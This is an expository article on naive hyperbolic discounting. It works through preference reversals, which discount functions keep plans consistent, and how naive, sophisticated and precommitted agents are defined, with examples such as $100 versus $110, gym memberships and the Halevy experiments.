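# Naive hyperbolic discounting: agents that re-plan without foreseeing their own changes of preference

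## Discounting, preference reversals and repeated planning

Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight an agent gives to a future outcome falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. The agent can therefore prefer one of two outcomes while both are far off and the other once they are near, even though the outcomes stay the same and it learns nothing new. A naive hyperbolic discounter does not foresee these reversals. It makes a plan assuming its preferences will last, starts to carry it out, later finds that another plan now seems better, and switches. Economists and psychologists use such agents to model procrastination, overspending and broken resolutions. Some machine learning researchers also use them when trying to infer what a person values from what the person does.

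In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They write that on 1 February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when 1 April comes, most people would put the work off, even though it means working an extra hour. They base this on common experience rather than data, but it fairly illustrates the preference reversal that the models have to reproduce.

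### An agent that chooses in sequence

Time is divided into periods, which are days here. On each day the agent is in some state, which covers everything about its situation that bears on the choice, such as where it is, how much money it has left and what it can still do. The agent takes an action, receives some utility and moves to a new state. Utility is how good an outcome is for the agent when it occurs, before any discounting. (The term for this in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, is reward.) A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might reach, or a probability for each action if the model allows for mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build their agents from these parts, with a "choice function" as the policy.

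A plan is what the agent now intends to do from today onwards. To compare plans, it needs some way to add up utilities that arrive on different days, and the usual way is to weight each one by its delay. If u(t) is the utility that a plan yields on day t, the agent on day t values the plan at

V(t) = d(0)·u(t) + d(1)·u(t+1) + d(2)·u(t+2) + …

where d is the discount function and d(0) = 1. The best plan on day t is the one with the highest V(t).

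The discount function d depends on a date's distance from the present, which changes as time passes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrates this with a glass of champagne on 26 September. A man may care about that glass especially because the date is his birthday. This reason applies equally in June and in August, so it belongs in the utility function. He may also care about the glass less in June than in August simply because it is further away in June. This effect belongs in d, and it changes every day. Strotz remarks that economists had commonly overlooked the difference between the two because it has no consequences in a theory that keeps the present date fixed.

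### Three discount functions

Under exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so each further day of delay lowers the weight by the same proportion. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) traces this model to Ramsey in 1928 and Samuelson in 1937, and describes it as the working model of choice over time for much of the twentieth century. Reinforcement learning also normally uses a constant discount factor (Benthall and Lujan, 2026, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*).

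Under hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. With k = 1, the first day of delay multiplies the weight by 1/2, the second by 2/3, the third by 3/4, and so on towards 1. The agent therefore discounts heavily for a day's wait that starts now but hardly at all for one that starts next year. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) gives a general hyperbola that can be written as (1 + at)^(−b/a). Setting a and b both equal to k gives 1/(1 + kt), and letting a shrink to zero gives an exponential curve. The weight's proportional rate of decline at delay t is b/(1 + at), which falls as the delay grows unless a is zero.

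Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Laibson named, uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ plays the same role as γ, and a β below 1 reduces the weight on everything that is not immediate. This differs from exponential discounting only in the step from today to tomorrow, and not at all if β = 1.

| Weight at a delay of | 0 days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
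| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.571 |

The exponential and hyperbolic agents in the table discount a reward one day away equally, but the hyperbolic agent gives a reward five days away more than five times as much weight as the exponential agent does. The quasi-hyperbolic agent, with the parameters Laibson used to draw his curve, cuts the value of any delayed reward by two fifths, and then by about one per cent for each day of delay.

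Both hyperbolic forms have what O'Donoghue and Rabin call present bias, meaning that the earlier of two moments gains relative weight as it gets closer. Researchers disagree about which form describes people better. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Present Bias* (2015), economists adopted the quasi-hyperbolic (β, δ) form largely because its mathematics is easier. O'Donoghue and Rabin have come to think that it is also the better psychology, since nearly all of the bias seems to be towards now, but they admit that there is little direct evidence comparing the forms. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie favours the pure hyperbola. He argues that it predicts in detail how a person sometimes resists a temptation while paying full attention to it, which is hard to explain with quasi-hyperbolic weights.

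### $100 or $110

In Evans and colleagues' version of the standard illustration, an agent chooses between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

Discounting applies to utility, not to payments themselves. A person who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market rate of interest, however impatient they are, and spend the money whenever they like. Ericson and Laibson credit Ramsey with the first clear statement of this. We therefore assume that the agent cannot borrow, enjoys each dollar on the day it arrives, and gets one unit of utility from each.

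On day 0, the $100 is 30 days away and is worth 100/31, or about 3.23. The $110 is 31 days away and is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and is worth 100. The $110 is one day away and is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the $100.

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Agent prefers |
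|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.17 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | neither |
| 8 | 11.11 | 11.00 | $100 |
| 1 | 50.00 | 36.67 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

To find the turning point, let n be the number of days until the $100. The agent prefers to wait when 110/(n + 2) is greater than 100/(n + 1). Multiplying out gives 110n + 110 > 100n + 200, or n > 9. On day 21, with nine days to go, the agent is indifferent, and from day 22 it prefers the $100. Both payments become more attractive as they approach, but the value of the $100 rises faster near the end. The ten per cent premium makes up for the extra day of delay only if the payment keeps more than 10/11 of its weight over that day, and the ratio (n + 1)/(n + 2) is above 10/11 only when n is above 9.

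An exponential discounter compares 100γ^n with 110γ^(n+1). The factor γ^n appears on both sides and cancels, and with it goes any dependence on distance. If γ exceeds 10/11, about 0.909, the agent waits at every distance. If γ is lower, it takes the $100 at every distance, and it would have announced as much a month ahead. Such an agent may be very impatient, but it never changes its mind about this pair of payments. (Strotz proved that only exponential discounting gives this guarantee for plans in general.)

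The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table of weights reverses its preference later and all at once. While both payments are in the future, β reduces their values by the same proportion, so the agent compares 100 with 110 × 0.99 = 108.9 and plans to wait. It still plans to wait on day 29. On day 30 it compares 100 with 110 × 0.594, about 65, and takes the $100.

Not every hyperbolic agent reverses its preference on this offer. The preference flips n = 10 − 1/k days before the earlier reward. With k = 0.2 that is five days before, and with k below 0.1 it never flips, because even on day 30 the premium outweighs the extra day's wait.

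A low exponential discount factor γ can explain why someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but it implies implausibly steep discounting over longer delays. The choice requires a γ below 10/11 a day, which leaves outcomes a month away with less than 6% of their weight and outcomes a year away with less than one part in a quadrillion. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a much milder example. An exponential discounter who cares just 1% more about today than tomorrow would give next year a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, and nobody is like that. Hyperbolic discounting only partly avoids this problem. The smallest k that produces a reversal on this offer, just over 0.1 per day, gives next year a weight of about 0.027, and the k = 1 of the worked example would make a dollar next year worth less than a third of a cent today. With β = 0.9 and δ = 1, an agent takes the $100 on day 30 (110 × 0.9 is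 99) and still gives next year 90% of its full weight. The worked example uses k = 1 per day because it makes the arithmetic easy, although it is far too steep to describe a real person.

A reversal in someone's choices does not prove that they discount hyperbolically. Ericson and Laibson list other models in which people choose more impatiently for the present than for the future, including models where people feel temptation only when choosing for the present and models where a promised payment might not arrive.

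### Planning again each day

The $100 offer involves a single choice, but most plans involve many, and an agent that re-plans at each one can gradually drift from its original plan. Suppose it has 110 units of food to eat over three days, its utility each day is the logarithm of what it eats, and k is again 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the food in proportion to the weights, which gives 60 units today, 30 tomorrow and 20 on the last day. The agent eats 60. The next morning, the weights on the two remaining days are 1 and 1/2 instead of 1/2 and 1/3, so the best split of the remaining 50 units is two to one. The agent eats 33.3 and leaves 16.7 for the last day, a sixth less than it first planned. The agent never chose the sequence 60, 33.3, 16.7 as a whole, because the first amount comes from the first day's plan and the other two come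 from the second day's.

Strotz drew repeated replanning as a chain of arcs. The agent follows its first plan until it reconsiders, then switches to a second plan and follows that until it reconsiders again. If it reconsiders continuously, it follows each plan only for the instant in which it makes it. Frequent replanning does not harm an exponential agent, because the relative weights on any two days don't change. With γ = 1/2, the agent gives the second day twice the weight of the third, whether it plans on the first morning or the second.

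The agent's discount function does not determine whether it foresees the change in its preferences when it plans. On day 0, the agent in the payment example prefers the $110 to the $100. What it expects to do on day 30 is a belief, and two agents with the same preferences can hold different beliefs.

On day 0, a naive agent and a sophisticated agent both prefer the $110. The naive agent expects to wait for it, while the sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the $100 when the day comes. If neither can commit beforehand, both take the $100 on day 30, and an observer could not tell them apart. They behave differently if someone offers them, on day 0, a contract that rules out the earlier payment. The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 110/32 − 100/31, or about 0.21 units of utility today, to sign it. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to wait anyway.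 A precommitted agent acts as if it had already signed, carrying out the plan that was best at the start whatever it later prefers. Partially naive agents expect some future present bias, but less than they will have.

Evans and colleagues give an example in which the agent has more options. Alice and Beth are both walking to a vegetarian café, which they each value more than a doughnut shop before discounting. The shortest route passes the doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes that route, comes within a few steps of the doughnuts and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, predicts that she would do the same and takes a longer route. If there were no detour, Beth would walk past the doughnut shop if she valued the café highly enough, correctly believing that she could resist. Otherwise she would go straight to another doughnut shop nearer her starting point, so foresight can also make her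 give up on the café sooner.

Foresight sometimes makes no difference to behaviour. In the food example, a sophisticated agent would also eat 60 units on the first day. It knows that it will split the remainder two to one and wishes it would not, but with logarithmic utility this does not change the best amount to eat today. Pollak established the general result for logarithmic savers in 1968. Outside such special cases, the direction of the effect matters for policy. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) point out that if sophisticated people always saved more than naive ones, campaigns to make people aware of their own inconsistency could usefully complement financial incentives to save.

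### Where the idea came from

The formal history starts with Strotz, who asked whether a person free to reconsider a consumption plan would stick to it, even if everything turned out as expected. He answered that the person generally would not. He called those who fail to notice the problem "spendthrifts". Those who do notice it can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. His paper describes naive agents, but its mathematics is about those who notice the problem. Pollak analysed naive behaviour formally in 1968 but, according to O'Donoghue and Rabin, only as a step towards a result about sophistication.

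Phelps and Pollak (1968) introduced the β and δ weights in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to model successive generations. In their model, u(t+1) was the utility of the agent's children, and β expressed how much the living favour themselves over all their descendants.

The hyperbolic discount curve came from experiments on animals. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a typical experiment, in which one lever gives an animal one food pellet immediately and another gives two pellets after three seconds. By varying the amounts and delays, the experimenter can measure how quickly a reward loses value with delay. *Avian Emotions* reports that pigeons which could earn a large reward by not pecking a key pecked anyway, took the small reward and lost a substantial amount of food. Changing the delay or the size of the reward typically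 reversed the choice. According to Laibson, Chung and Herrnstein proposed in 1967 that a reward t periods away gets the weight 1/t. That formula is undefined for an immediate reward, where t is zero, and the 1 in the denominator of 1/(1 + kt) fixes this. Ainslie studied self-control in pigeons in the 1970s and later based a theory of human impulsiveness on the hyperbolic curve.

According to *Behavioral models of impulsivity in relation to ADHD*, the vast majority of behavioural data indicate a hyperbolic relation between delay and value. This is good evidence against the exponential curve but weaker evidence for the exact hyperbola, because psychologists have mostly compared those two curves and, as O'Donoghue and Rabin complain, have not considered others.

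Researchers combined the two lines of work in the 1990s. Laibson took the weights from Phelps and Pollak, applied them to a single person at different times, and used them to explain why people put their savings where they cannot easily reach them. He assumed that consumers foresee their own reversals, whereas Akerlof's 1991 study of procrastination had assumed that people do not. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin noted that these researchers stated their assumptions about foresight but did not argue for them. O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled naive and sophisticated people with the same β and the same task, so any difference in behaviour had to come from foresight.

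## Which discount functions keep plans consistent

An agent's plans are consistent if it never abandons one unless it learns something new. Strotz proved in 1955 that when the weight an agent puts on an outcome depends only on the outcome's delay, the agent's plans are consistent only if it discounts exponentially.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define consistency precisely. Take any two streams of utility, x and y, each with an amount for every day. A discount function is consistent if an agent that prefers y to x when both start today also prefers y to x when both start n days from now, for every n. In symbols:

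if Σ d(t)·x(t) < Σ d(t)·y(t), then Σ d(t + n)·x(t) < Σ d(t + n)·y(t)

An agent ranks the streams using the weights d(t) on the day they start and d(t + n) when n days earlier. The condition makes the two rankings agree.

### Why only exponential weights work

The proof needs only two rewards, one day apart. Suppose that all the weights are positive, and that the agent can have utility a after t days or utility b after t + 1 days. It prefers to wait for b when b·d(t + 1) > a·d(t), which is the same as

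d(t + 1)/d(t) > a/b

The left side is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps when it moves from t days away to t + 1. If this fraction differs from d(1)/d(0) for some t, we can choose a and b so that a/b lies between the two fractions. The agent then prefers one reward when they are 0 and 1 days away, and the other when they are t and t + 1 days away. That is a reversal, so a consistent agent must have d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(1)/d(0) for every t. Since d(0) = 1, writing γ for d(1) gives d(t) = γ^t. Conversely, if d(t) = γ^t, moving both streams n days away multiplies both sums by γ^n, which cannot change their order.

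The proof also shows how to construct a pair of rewards that will make any given time-inconsistent agent reverse its preference. With k = 1, the first day of delay reduces the weight a hyperbolic discounter gives a reward to 1/2 of what it was, and the thirty-first day reduces it to 31/32 of what it was the day before. Any pair with a/b between 0.5 and 0.969 will therefore make the agent switch at some point in those thirty days. Rewards of 100 and 110 are in this range, with a ratio of 0.909.

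The theorem covers weights that hardly look like impatience. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider an agent that gives full weight to rewards at the present step and the next one, and none to later rewards. It can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits a step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At each step the agent plans to collect at the next one, then makes the same plan again when that step comes, so it never collects anything. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same flaw, although Lattimore and Hutter think it seldom does serious harm there, presumably because few games have rewards of this kind.

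An agent loses little by re-planning if its discounting is only slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the loss, measured by the agent's initial weights, from following its changing preferences instead of its initial plan. The bound adds up the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times, so rounding errors in a set of exponential weights can cause only a small loss.

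### Weights tied to dates

The proof assumes that weight depends only on delay. An agent could instead give each calendar date a permanent weight, such as 0.8 for 1 March and 0.3 for 2 March. Such an agent will never change its plans, whatever the weights are, because it uses the same numbers every time it compares two future dates.

Lattimore and Hutter give the general condition. Let d_s(T) be the weight that the agent, on day s, gives to utility on day T. The agent is consistent if and only if, for every s, there is a constant α_s such that

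d_s(T) = α_s·d_0(T) for all T from day s onwards

For an agent's plans to stay consistent, its weights on day s must be proportional to the weights it gave the same dates at the start. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so it doesn't change their ranking. Strotz's result follows if we also assume that the weights depend only on delay. Then d_s(T) = d(T − s), and setting s = 1 gives d(T − 1) = α_1·d(T), so each further day of delay divides the weight by α_1.

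An agent that ignores everything after 31 December is therefore consistent, but one that ignores everything more than thirty days ahead is not. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a smoother case, in which the weight on date T is a negative power of T, such as 1/T². On day 10, this agent gives the next day 83% as much weight as the current day, and on day 100 the figure is 98%. The agent grows more patient with age but never departs from a plan, because its earlier plans used the same weights. More recently, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from exponential discounting to a class of consistent date-based weights.

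A hyperbolic discount function can keep plans consistent if its weights are tied to fixed dates. Consider an agent that gives date T the weight 1/(1 + T), counting from a fixed day 0, and can choose the $100 on day 30 or the $110 on day 31. On day 0 it values them at 100/31 and 110/32, as the hyperbolic discounter does, and prefers to wait. On day 30 the weights are still in the ratio of 1/31 to 1/32, so it still waits. On day 0 the two agents would answer every question about future payments identically.

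But the date-based agent is odd in another way. Offer it $100 today or $110 tomorrow on day 0, and it takes the $100. Make the same offer on day 30 and it waits. Its behaviour depends on some special starting date, and it is not obvious what that would be for a person. (Age is one candidate. An unknown risk that began on a particular day is another, and probably a better one.)

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

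Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: on any one day, the agent's ranking of two payments stays the same if both move further away by the same amount.
- Time invariance: the agent gives the same answer to the same offer whenever someone makes it, as long as the delays from that day are the same.
- Time consistency: the agent ranks two payments on fixed dates in the same way on whatever day it considers them.

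Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third, and his experiment illustrates why. He measured how much people would need in a week's time to give up $100 immediately (A). On the same day, he measured how much they would need in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4 (B). In week 4, he asked again how much they would need a week later to give up $100 immediately (C). Under stationarity, A equals B; under invariance, A equals C; and under consistency, B equals C.

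| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in delay | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic in delay | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic in calendar date | no | no | yes |
| Exponential, but with a γ that changes from month to month | yes | no | no |

The agent with the changing γ discounts exponentially at any given time, but it still abandons its plans. If its daily γ is 0.95 in January and 0.85 in February, it plans in January to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 in February.

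According to Halevy, most of the literature has assumed time invariance without saying so. Under that assumption, preferences are consistent exactly when they are stationary, and a researcher can predict reversals by asking questions on a single day. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement but stationarity has none. Someone who wants wine on day 10 in particular violates stationarity, but does not disagree with their future self about whether to have it that day.

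Halevy's main experiment had 117 usable subjects, all first-year students taking an economics course in Vancouver. On the $100 questions, 41 of them satisfied all three properties. Fifty-one made non-stationary choices on the first day, but 15 of those kept the same ranking four weeks later. Sixty-one changed their ranking, including 25 who had made stationary choices on the first day. The one-day test therefore wrongly flagged the 15 and missed the 25. Only three of the 117 behaved like standard hyperbolic discounters, who are impatient about the present, more patient about week 4, and just as impatient as before when week 4 arrives. In a second version of the experiment, five of 59 did.

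These counts may understate how common hyperbolic discounters are. They depend on two answers, given weeks apart, matching to the dollar, although the count of three doesn't change when Halevy allows a dollar of slack. Also, the rewards were money, which people need not spend on the day they get it. Some subjects were probably short of cash, since about a third of those whose answers changed with the calendar took every immediate payment on one of the lists.

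### An agent unsure how risky it is to wait

A reward may vanish while the agent waits for it, for example because a rival eats the food or the person who promised the money defaults. If the reward vanishes at a known constant rate λ (the hazard rate), it survives for t days with probability e^(−λt), and an agent that maximises its expected reward will discount exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers an agent that does not know λ.

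Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has the density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k). The weight on a reward t days away is the chance that it survives, averaged over all values of λ from zero upwards:

d(t) = ∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. At short delays, the possibility of a very high hazard quickly lowers the average. If a reward has lasted for months, the hazard is probably low, so one more month adds little risk.

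The blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* takes this result to mean that hyperbolic discounting might be rational after all. Perhaps so, but an agent that discounts for this reason does not reverse its plans. When the reward is still there after s days, the agent has learned something about λ. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies its prior density by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long, and gets a density proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)). This is another exponential distribution, and its mean is k/(1 + ks). The agent now gives a reward u days further on the weight

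1/(1 + ku/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + u)) = d(s + u)/d(s)

These are the weights it gave the same dates on day 0, all divided by d(s), so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

In the $100 or $110 case with k = 1, the agent's average estimate of the hazard falls from 1 per day on day 0 to 1/31 per day on day 30. It then values the later payment at $110 × 31/32, or about $106.6, and waits. If a stranger offered the same agent $100 today or $110 tomorrow, it would take the $100, because it has no evidence that the stranger is reliable. Halevy suggests that something similar explains the choices of some subjects who were non-stationary but consistent. They may not have trusted the experimenter at first, but may have been willing to wait another week once the money was there in week 4.

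Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model cannot explain why people put off their tax returns. They argue that, under the model, someone who planned in February to do the work on 1 April should be even more determined by the end of March, because the task has not gone away, which suggests that the hazard is low. This is right if the two options can vanish separately, since the survival of both is then twice the evidence. (In the dollar example, it would raise the value of the $110 on day 30 to about 108.2.) If a single hazard threatens both, their relative weights do not change. The agent has no reason to switch in either case.

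Dasgupta and Maskin also describe an agent that is right to switch. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more and will probably ripen later, though either crop might ripen early. The bird starts with the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As the days pass and nothing ripens, an early crop becomes less likely on both bushes, but this matters more for the blackberries because they are worth more. At some point the bird moves to the raspberries, as it had always planned to do if the blackberries had not ripened by then. It would have gained nothing by accepting an offer on the first day to make the switch impossible. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges that suit such situations, and that these urges mislead them in experiments where the food never comes early.

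### Noisy foresight

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) derives the same hyperbola for a perfectly patient agent, one that cares about next month as much as today. The agent estimates a future utility by imagining it, which gives the true value plus random noise. It then combines this signal with its prior beliefs about how good such things usually are, giving the prior more weight when the signal is noisier.

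Suppose that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, as σ²t, and that the prior has mean zero and variance v. On average, the agent then estimates a utility u at delay t as

u/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/v

The agent behaves as if it discounted hyperbolically, with α in place of k.

Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts reversals. With α = 1, the agent's average estimates of the $100 and the $110 equal the hyperbolic discounter's values, so on average it plans to wait and then takes the $100, though any one agent's estimates may be higher or lower. The agent changes its mind because it has learned more about the nearer reward, which it now sees clearly, so the reversal does not violate time consistency. Gabaix and Laibson note that it acts like a naive hyperbolic discounter and does not want to commit itself. It should prefer to keep its options open, since it will know more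 later, whereas a naive agent without this uncertainty sees no benefit in either committing or keeping its options open.

The model also implies that people and animals discount less when they understand the choice better. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. A fixed k cannot easily explain this difference, but noise is not the only possible cause.

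### Complexity

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, produced hyperbolic curves without any delay in payment. They asked people to value delayed sums, such as $50 in twelve months, and matching sums paid immediately, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. The immediate payment is worth about $30.60, however impatient the person is. But people reacted too little to the number of reductions. They marked the money down too much for one or two reductions and too little for many, which gives a curve that is steep at first and flat later. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the answers about immediate payments gave a β of 0.85.

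Enke and colleagues found other signs that the hyperbolic shape comes from mistakes. People who were less sure of their answers, or who answered the same question differently when it was repeated, had more hyperbolic discount curves, and harder wording made the curves more hyperbolic. They attribute about 85% of the decline in impatience at longer delays in their data to such errors.

These errors are no reason to expect people to reverse their plans. The relevant test delays both payments by the same amount and checks whether people become more patient. With real delays, they became considerably more patient. But the effect was no larger in people who were unsure of their answers, and it did not appear in the shrinking-money questions. The errors likely don't produce this effect because people misjudge the interval between the two payments, which stays the same as both approach. So something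 other than complexity makes people more impatient about the present. However, the test compares answers given on one day, so in Halevy's terms it measures stationarity and doesn't show whether anyone will abandon a plan.

### What a measured hyperbolic curve shows

| Source of the hyperbolic curve | Does the choice switch to the $100 as it gets close? |
|---|---|
| Weights that depend on delay | Yes, with no new information |
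| Weights that depend on the date | No |
| An unknown hazard rate | No, because the agent lowers its estimate of the hazard |
| Noisy simulation of the future | Yes, on average, because the agent sees the near reward more clearly |
| Errors in handling a complex question | No reason to expect it |

A hyperbolic curve from one day's choices is evidence against a constant exponential discount rate applied without error. A researcher who uses the curve to predict that a person will abandon a plan must also assume that the person will weigh the same delays the same way later, and that the curve reflects preferences rather than risk or mistakes. An exponential curve doesn't guarantee that someone will stick to a plan either, since 25 of Halevy's subjects were stationary but inconsistent.

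Watching a plan fail is better evidence, but the blackbird and the agent with noisy foresight also change their plans. To identify the hyperbolic discounter of the worked example, a researcher must ask the same person about the same dated rewards on both days and make sure the person learned nothing relevant in between. Rewards that people consume on the day they receive them make a better test than money.

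## Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents defined

If an agent's preferences will reverse, its utilities and discount function do not fully determine what it does. A model must also specify which plan the agent follows and what it expects to do later. Skalse and Abate give three definitions that do this and compare them in an example about a gym.

### Buying a gym membership

On day 0, an agent can go home, which gives it a utility of 0, or buy a gym membership, which gives it −1. If it buys the membership, then on day 1 it can go home or exercise. Exercising gives it −16 that day and 30 on day 2. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it multiplies utility t days away by d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

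On day 0, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going straight home is worth 0, and buying a membership without using it is worth −1, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. But on day 1, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

| Agent | Day 0 | Day 1 | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | buys | exercises | −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | – | 0 |
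| Naive | buys | goes home | −1 |

The precommitted agent carries out the plan from day 0. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it does not buy. The naive agent buys because it expects to exercise, but then goes home and ends up with the outcome it ranked last on day 0.

The agents differ only when the benefit, b, is between 27 and 32. On day 0, the plan to exercise is worth −9 + b/3, which is positive if b is above 27. On day 1, exercising is worth −16 + b/2, which is positive if b is above 32. If b is below 27, none of the three agents buys a membership, and if it is above 32, all three buy one and use it. If b is between 27 and 32, the naive agent wastes its money on a membership it doesn't use.

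No exponential discounter buys and then skips. On day 0, such an agent values buying and exercising at

−1 + γ(−16 + 30γ)

Since buying costs 1, the agent buys only if the expression in brackets is positive. That expression is also the value of exercising on day 1, so an agent that had reason to buy also has reason to exercise. The agent buys if γ is above about 0.59 and, once it is a member, exercises if γ is above about 0.53. An agent with a γ between the two would use a free membership but would not pay for one.

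### The definitions

Let h be the history so far, meaning all the states and actions up to now. Let V_n(π, h) be the expected value of following policy π from here on, with weights that start at d(n):

V_n(π, h) = E[d(n)·u₀ + d(n + 1)·u₁ + d(n + 2)·u₂ + …]

Here u₀ is the utility the agent gets now, u₁ the utility one day later, and so on. V_0 uses the agent's present weights. On day t, V_t uses the weights that the agent gave the same dates on day 0. Skalse and Abate's definitions then come to this:

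- A policy π is precommitted (they call it "resolute") if, after every history of t steps, no other policy has a higher V_t.
- A policy π is naive if, after every history, each action it might take is the first action of some plan that maximises V_0.
- A policy π is sophisticated if, after every history, each action it might take has the highest V_0 among the available actions, given that the agent will follow π afterwards.

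Naive and sophisticated agents both judge by V_0, so on any given day they have the same preferences as each other. But a naive agent assumes that it will carry out the rest of its plan, while a sophisticated agent assumes that it will act according to its own policy. Unlike either of them, the precommitted agent can act on day 1 against its day-1 preferences.

The definition of a sophisticated policy π refers to π itself, but when the problem has a last day, we can find π by working backwards. On the last day nothing follows, so the agent takes the best available action. On the day before, it chooses the best action given what it will do on the last day, and so on back to the start. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) describes this as a game between the agent's selves on different days, in which each self makes its best choice given what the later ones will do. Game theorists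 call the solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is why control theorists often call sophisticated behaviour an "equilibrium" strategy.

Economists usually define naivety a little differently. In Sarver's account, which follows O'Donoghue and Rabin, a naive person has a β below 1 today but believes it will be 1 from tomorrow. For quasi-hyperbolic discounters, this is the same belief as in Skalse and Abate's definition, because β multiplies everything in any two plans that begin tomorrow and cancels when the agent compares them. The agent's present preferences about the future are therefore those of someone with β = 1. (A partially naive agent expects a β between its true one and 1.) A pure hyperbolic discounter has no β. The naive agent in the gym example expects to keep weighting day 1 against day 2 in the ratio of 3 to 2, as it does on day 0, but does not expect to become an exponential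 discounter.

### How the naive agent chooses

Skalse and Abate define the value of each action to a naive agent as

Q_N(s, a) = E[u(s, a) + max V_1(π, s′)]

where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all policies π. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_N. On day 0 of the gym example, buying is worth −1 plus the larger of 2 (exercising) and 0 (going home), which makes 1. The agent's mistake is in the maximum. By choosing the policy that is best by today's weights, it treats all its future actions as if it could decide them now.

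As a procedure, this has four steps:

1. Find the best plan from the current state, using the weights d(0), d(1), d(2) and so on.
2. Take the first action in that plan.
3. Discard the rest of the plan.
4. In the next state, start again from step 1.

The procedure also applies beyond artificial agents. In *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a shareholder who is unaware that their preferences are time-inconsistent re-solves the whole problem of when to take dividends at every moment, and uses each answer only for the moment in which it was found.

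For a precommitted agent, the action value also depends on the day t:

Q_P(s, t, a) = E[d(t)·u(s, a) + max V_(t+1)(π, s′)]

On day 1 this gives −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 for exercising, so the agent exercises. Skalse and Abate print the formula without the factor d(t), which must be a mistake. Without it, exercising would be worth −16 + 10 = −6 and the precommitted agent would go home, which contradicts their account of the example.

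### One index in a recursion

Evans and colleagues describe naive and sophisticated agents with a single pair of equations. Their agents plan by simulating their own future choices, and keep track of how far away each simulated moment is. If j is that delay, the expected utility of an action is

EU(s, a, j) = d(j)·u(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′, j + 1)]

where a′ is the action that the agent expects to take in the next state. To predict a′, the agent runs a model of its own choice rule C. This rule picks actions by softmax, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α·EU). The agents differ in the delay that they give to this rule:

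- naive: a′ comes from C(s′, j + 1)
- sophisticated: a′ comes from C(s′, 0)

When either agent really acts, it uses C(s, 0).

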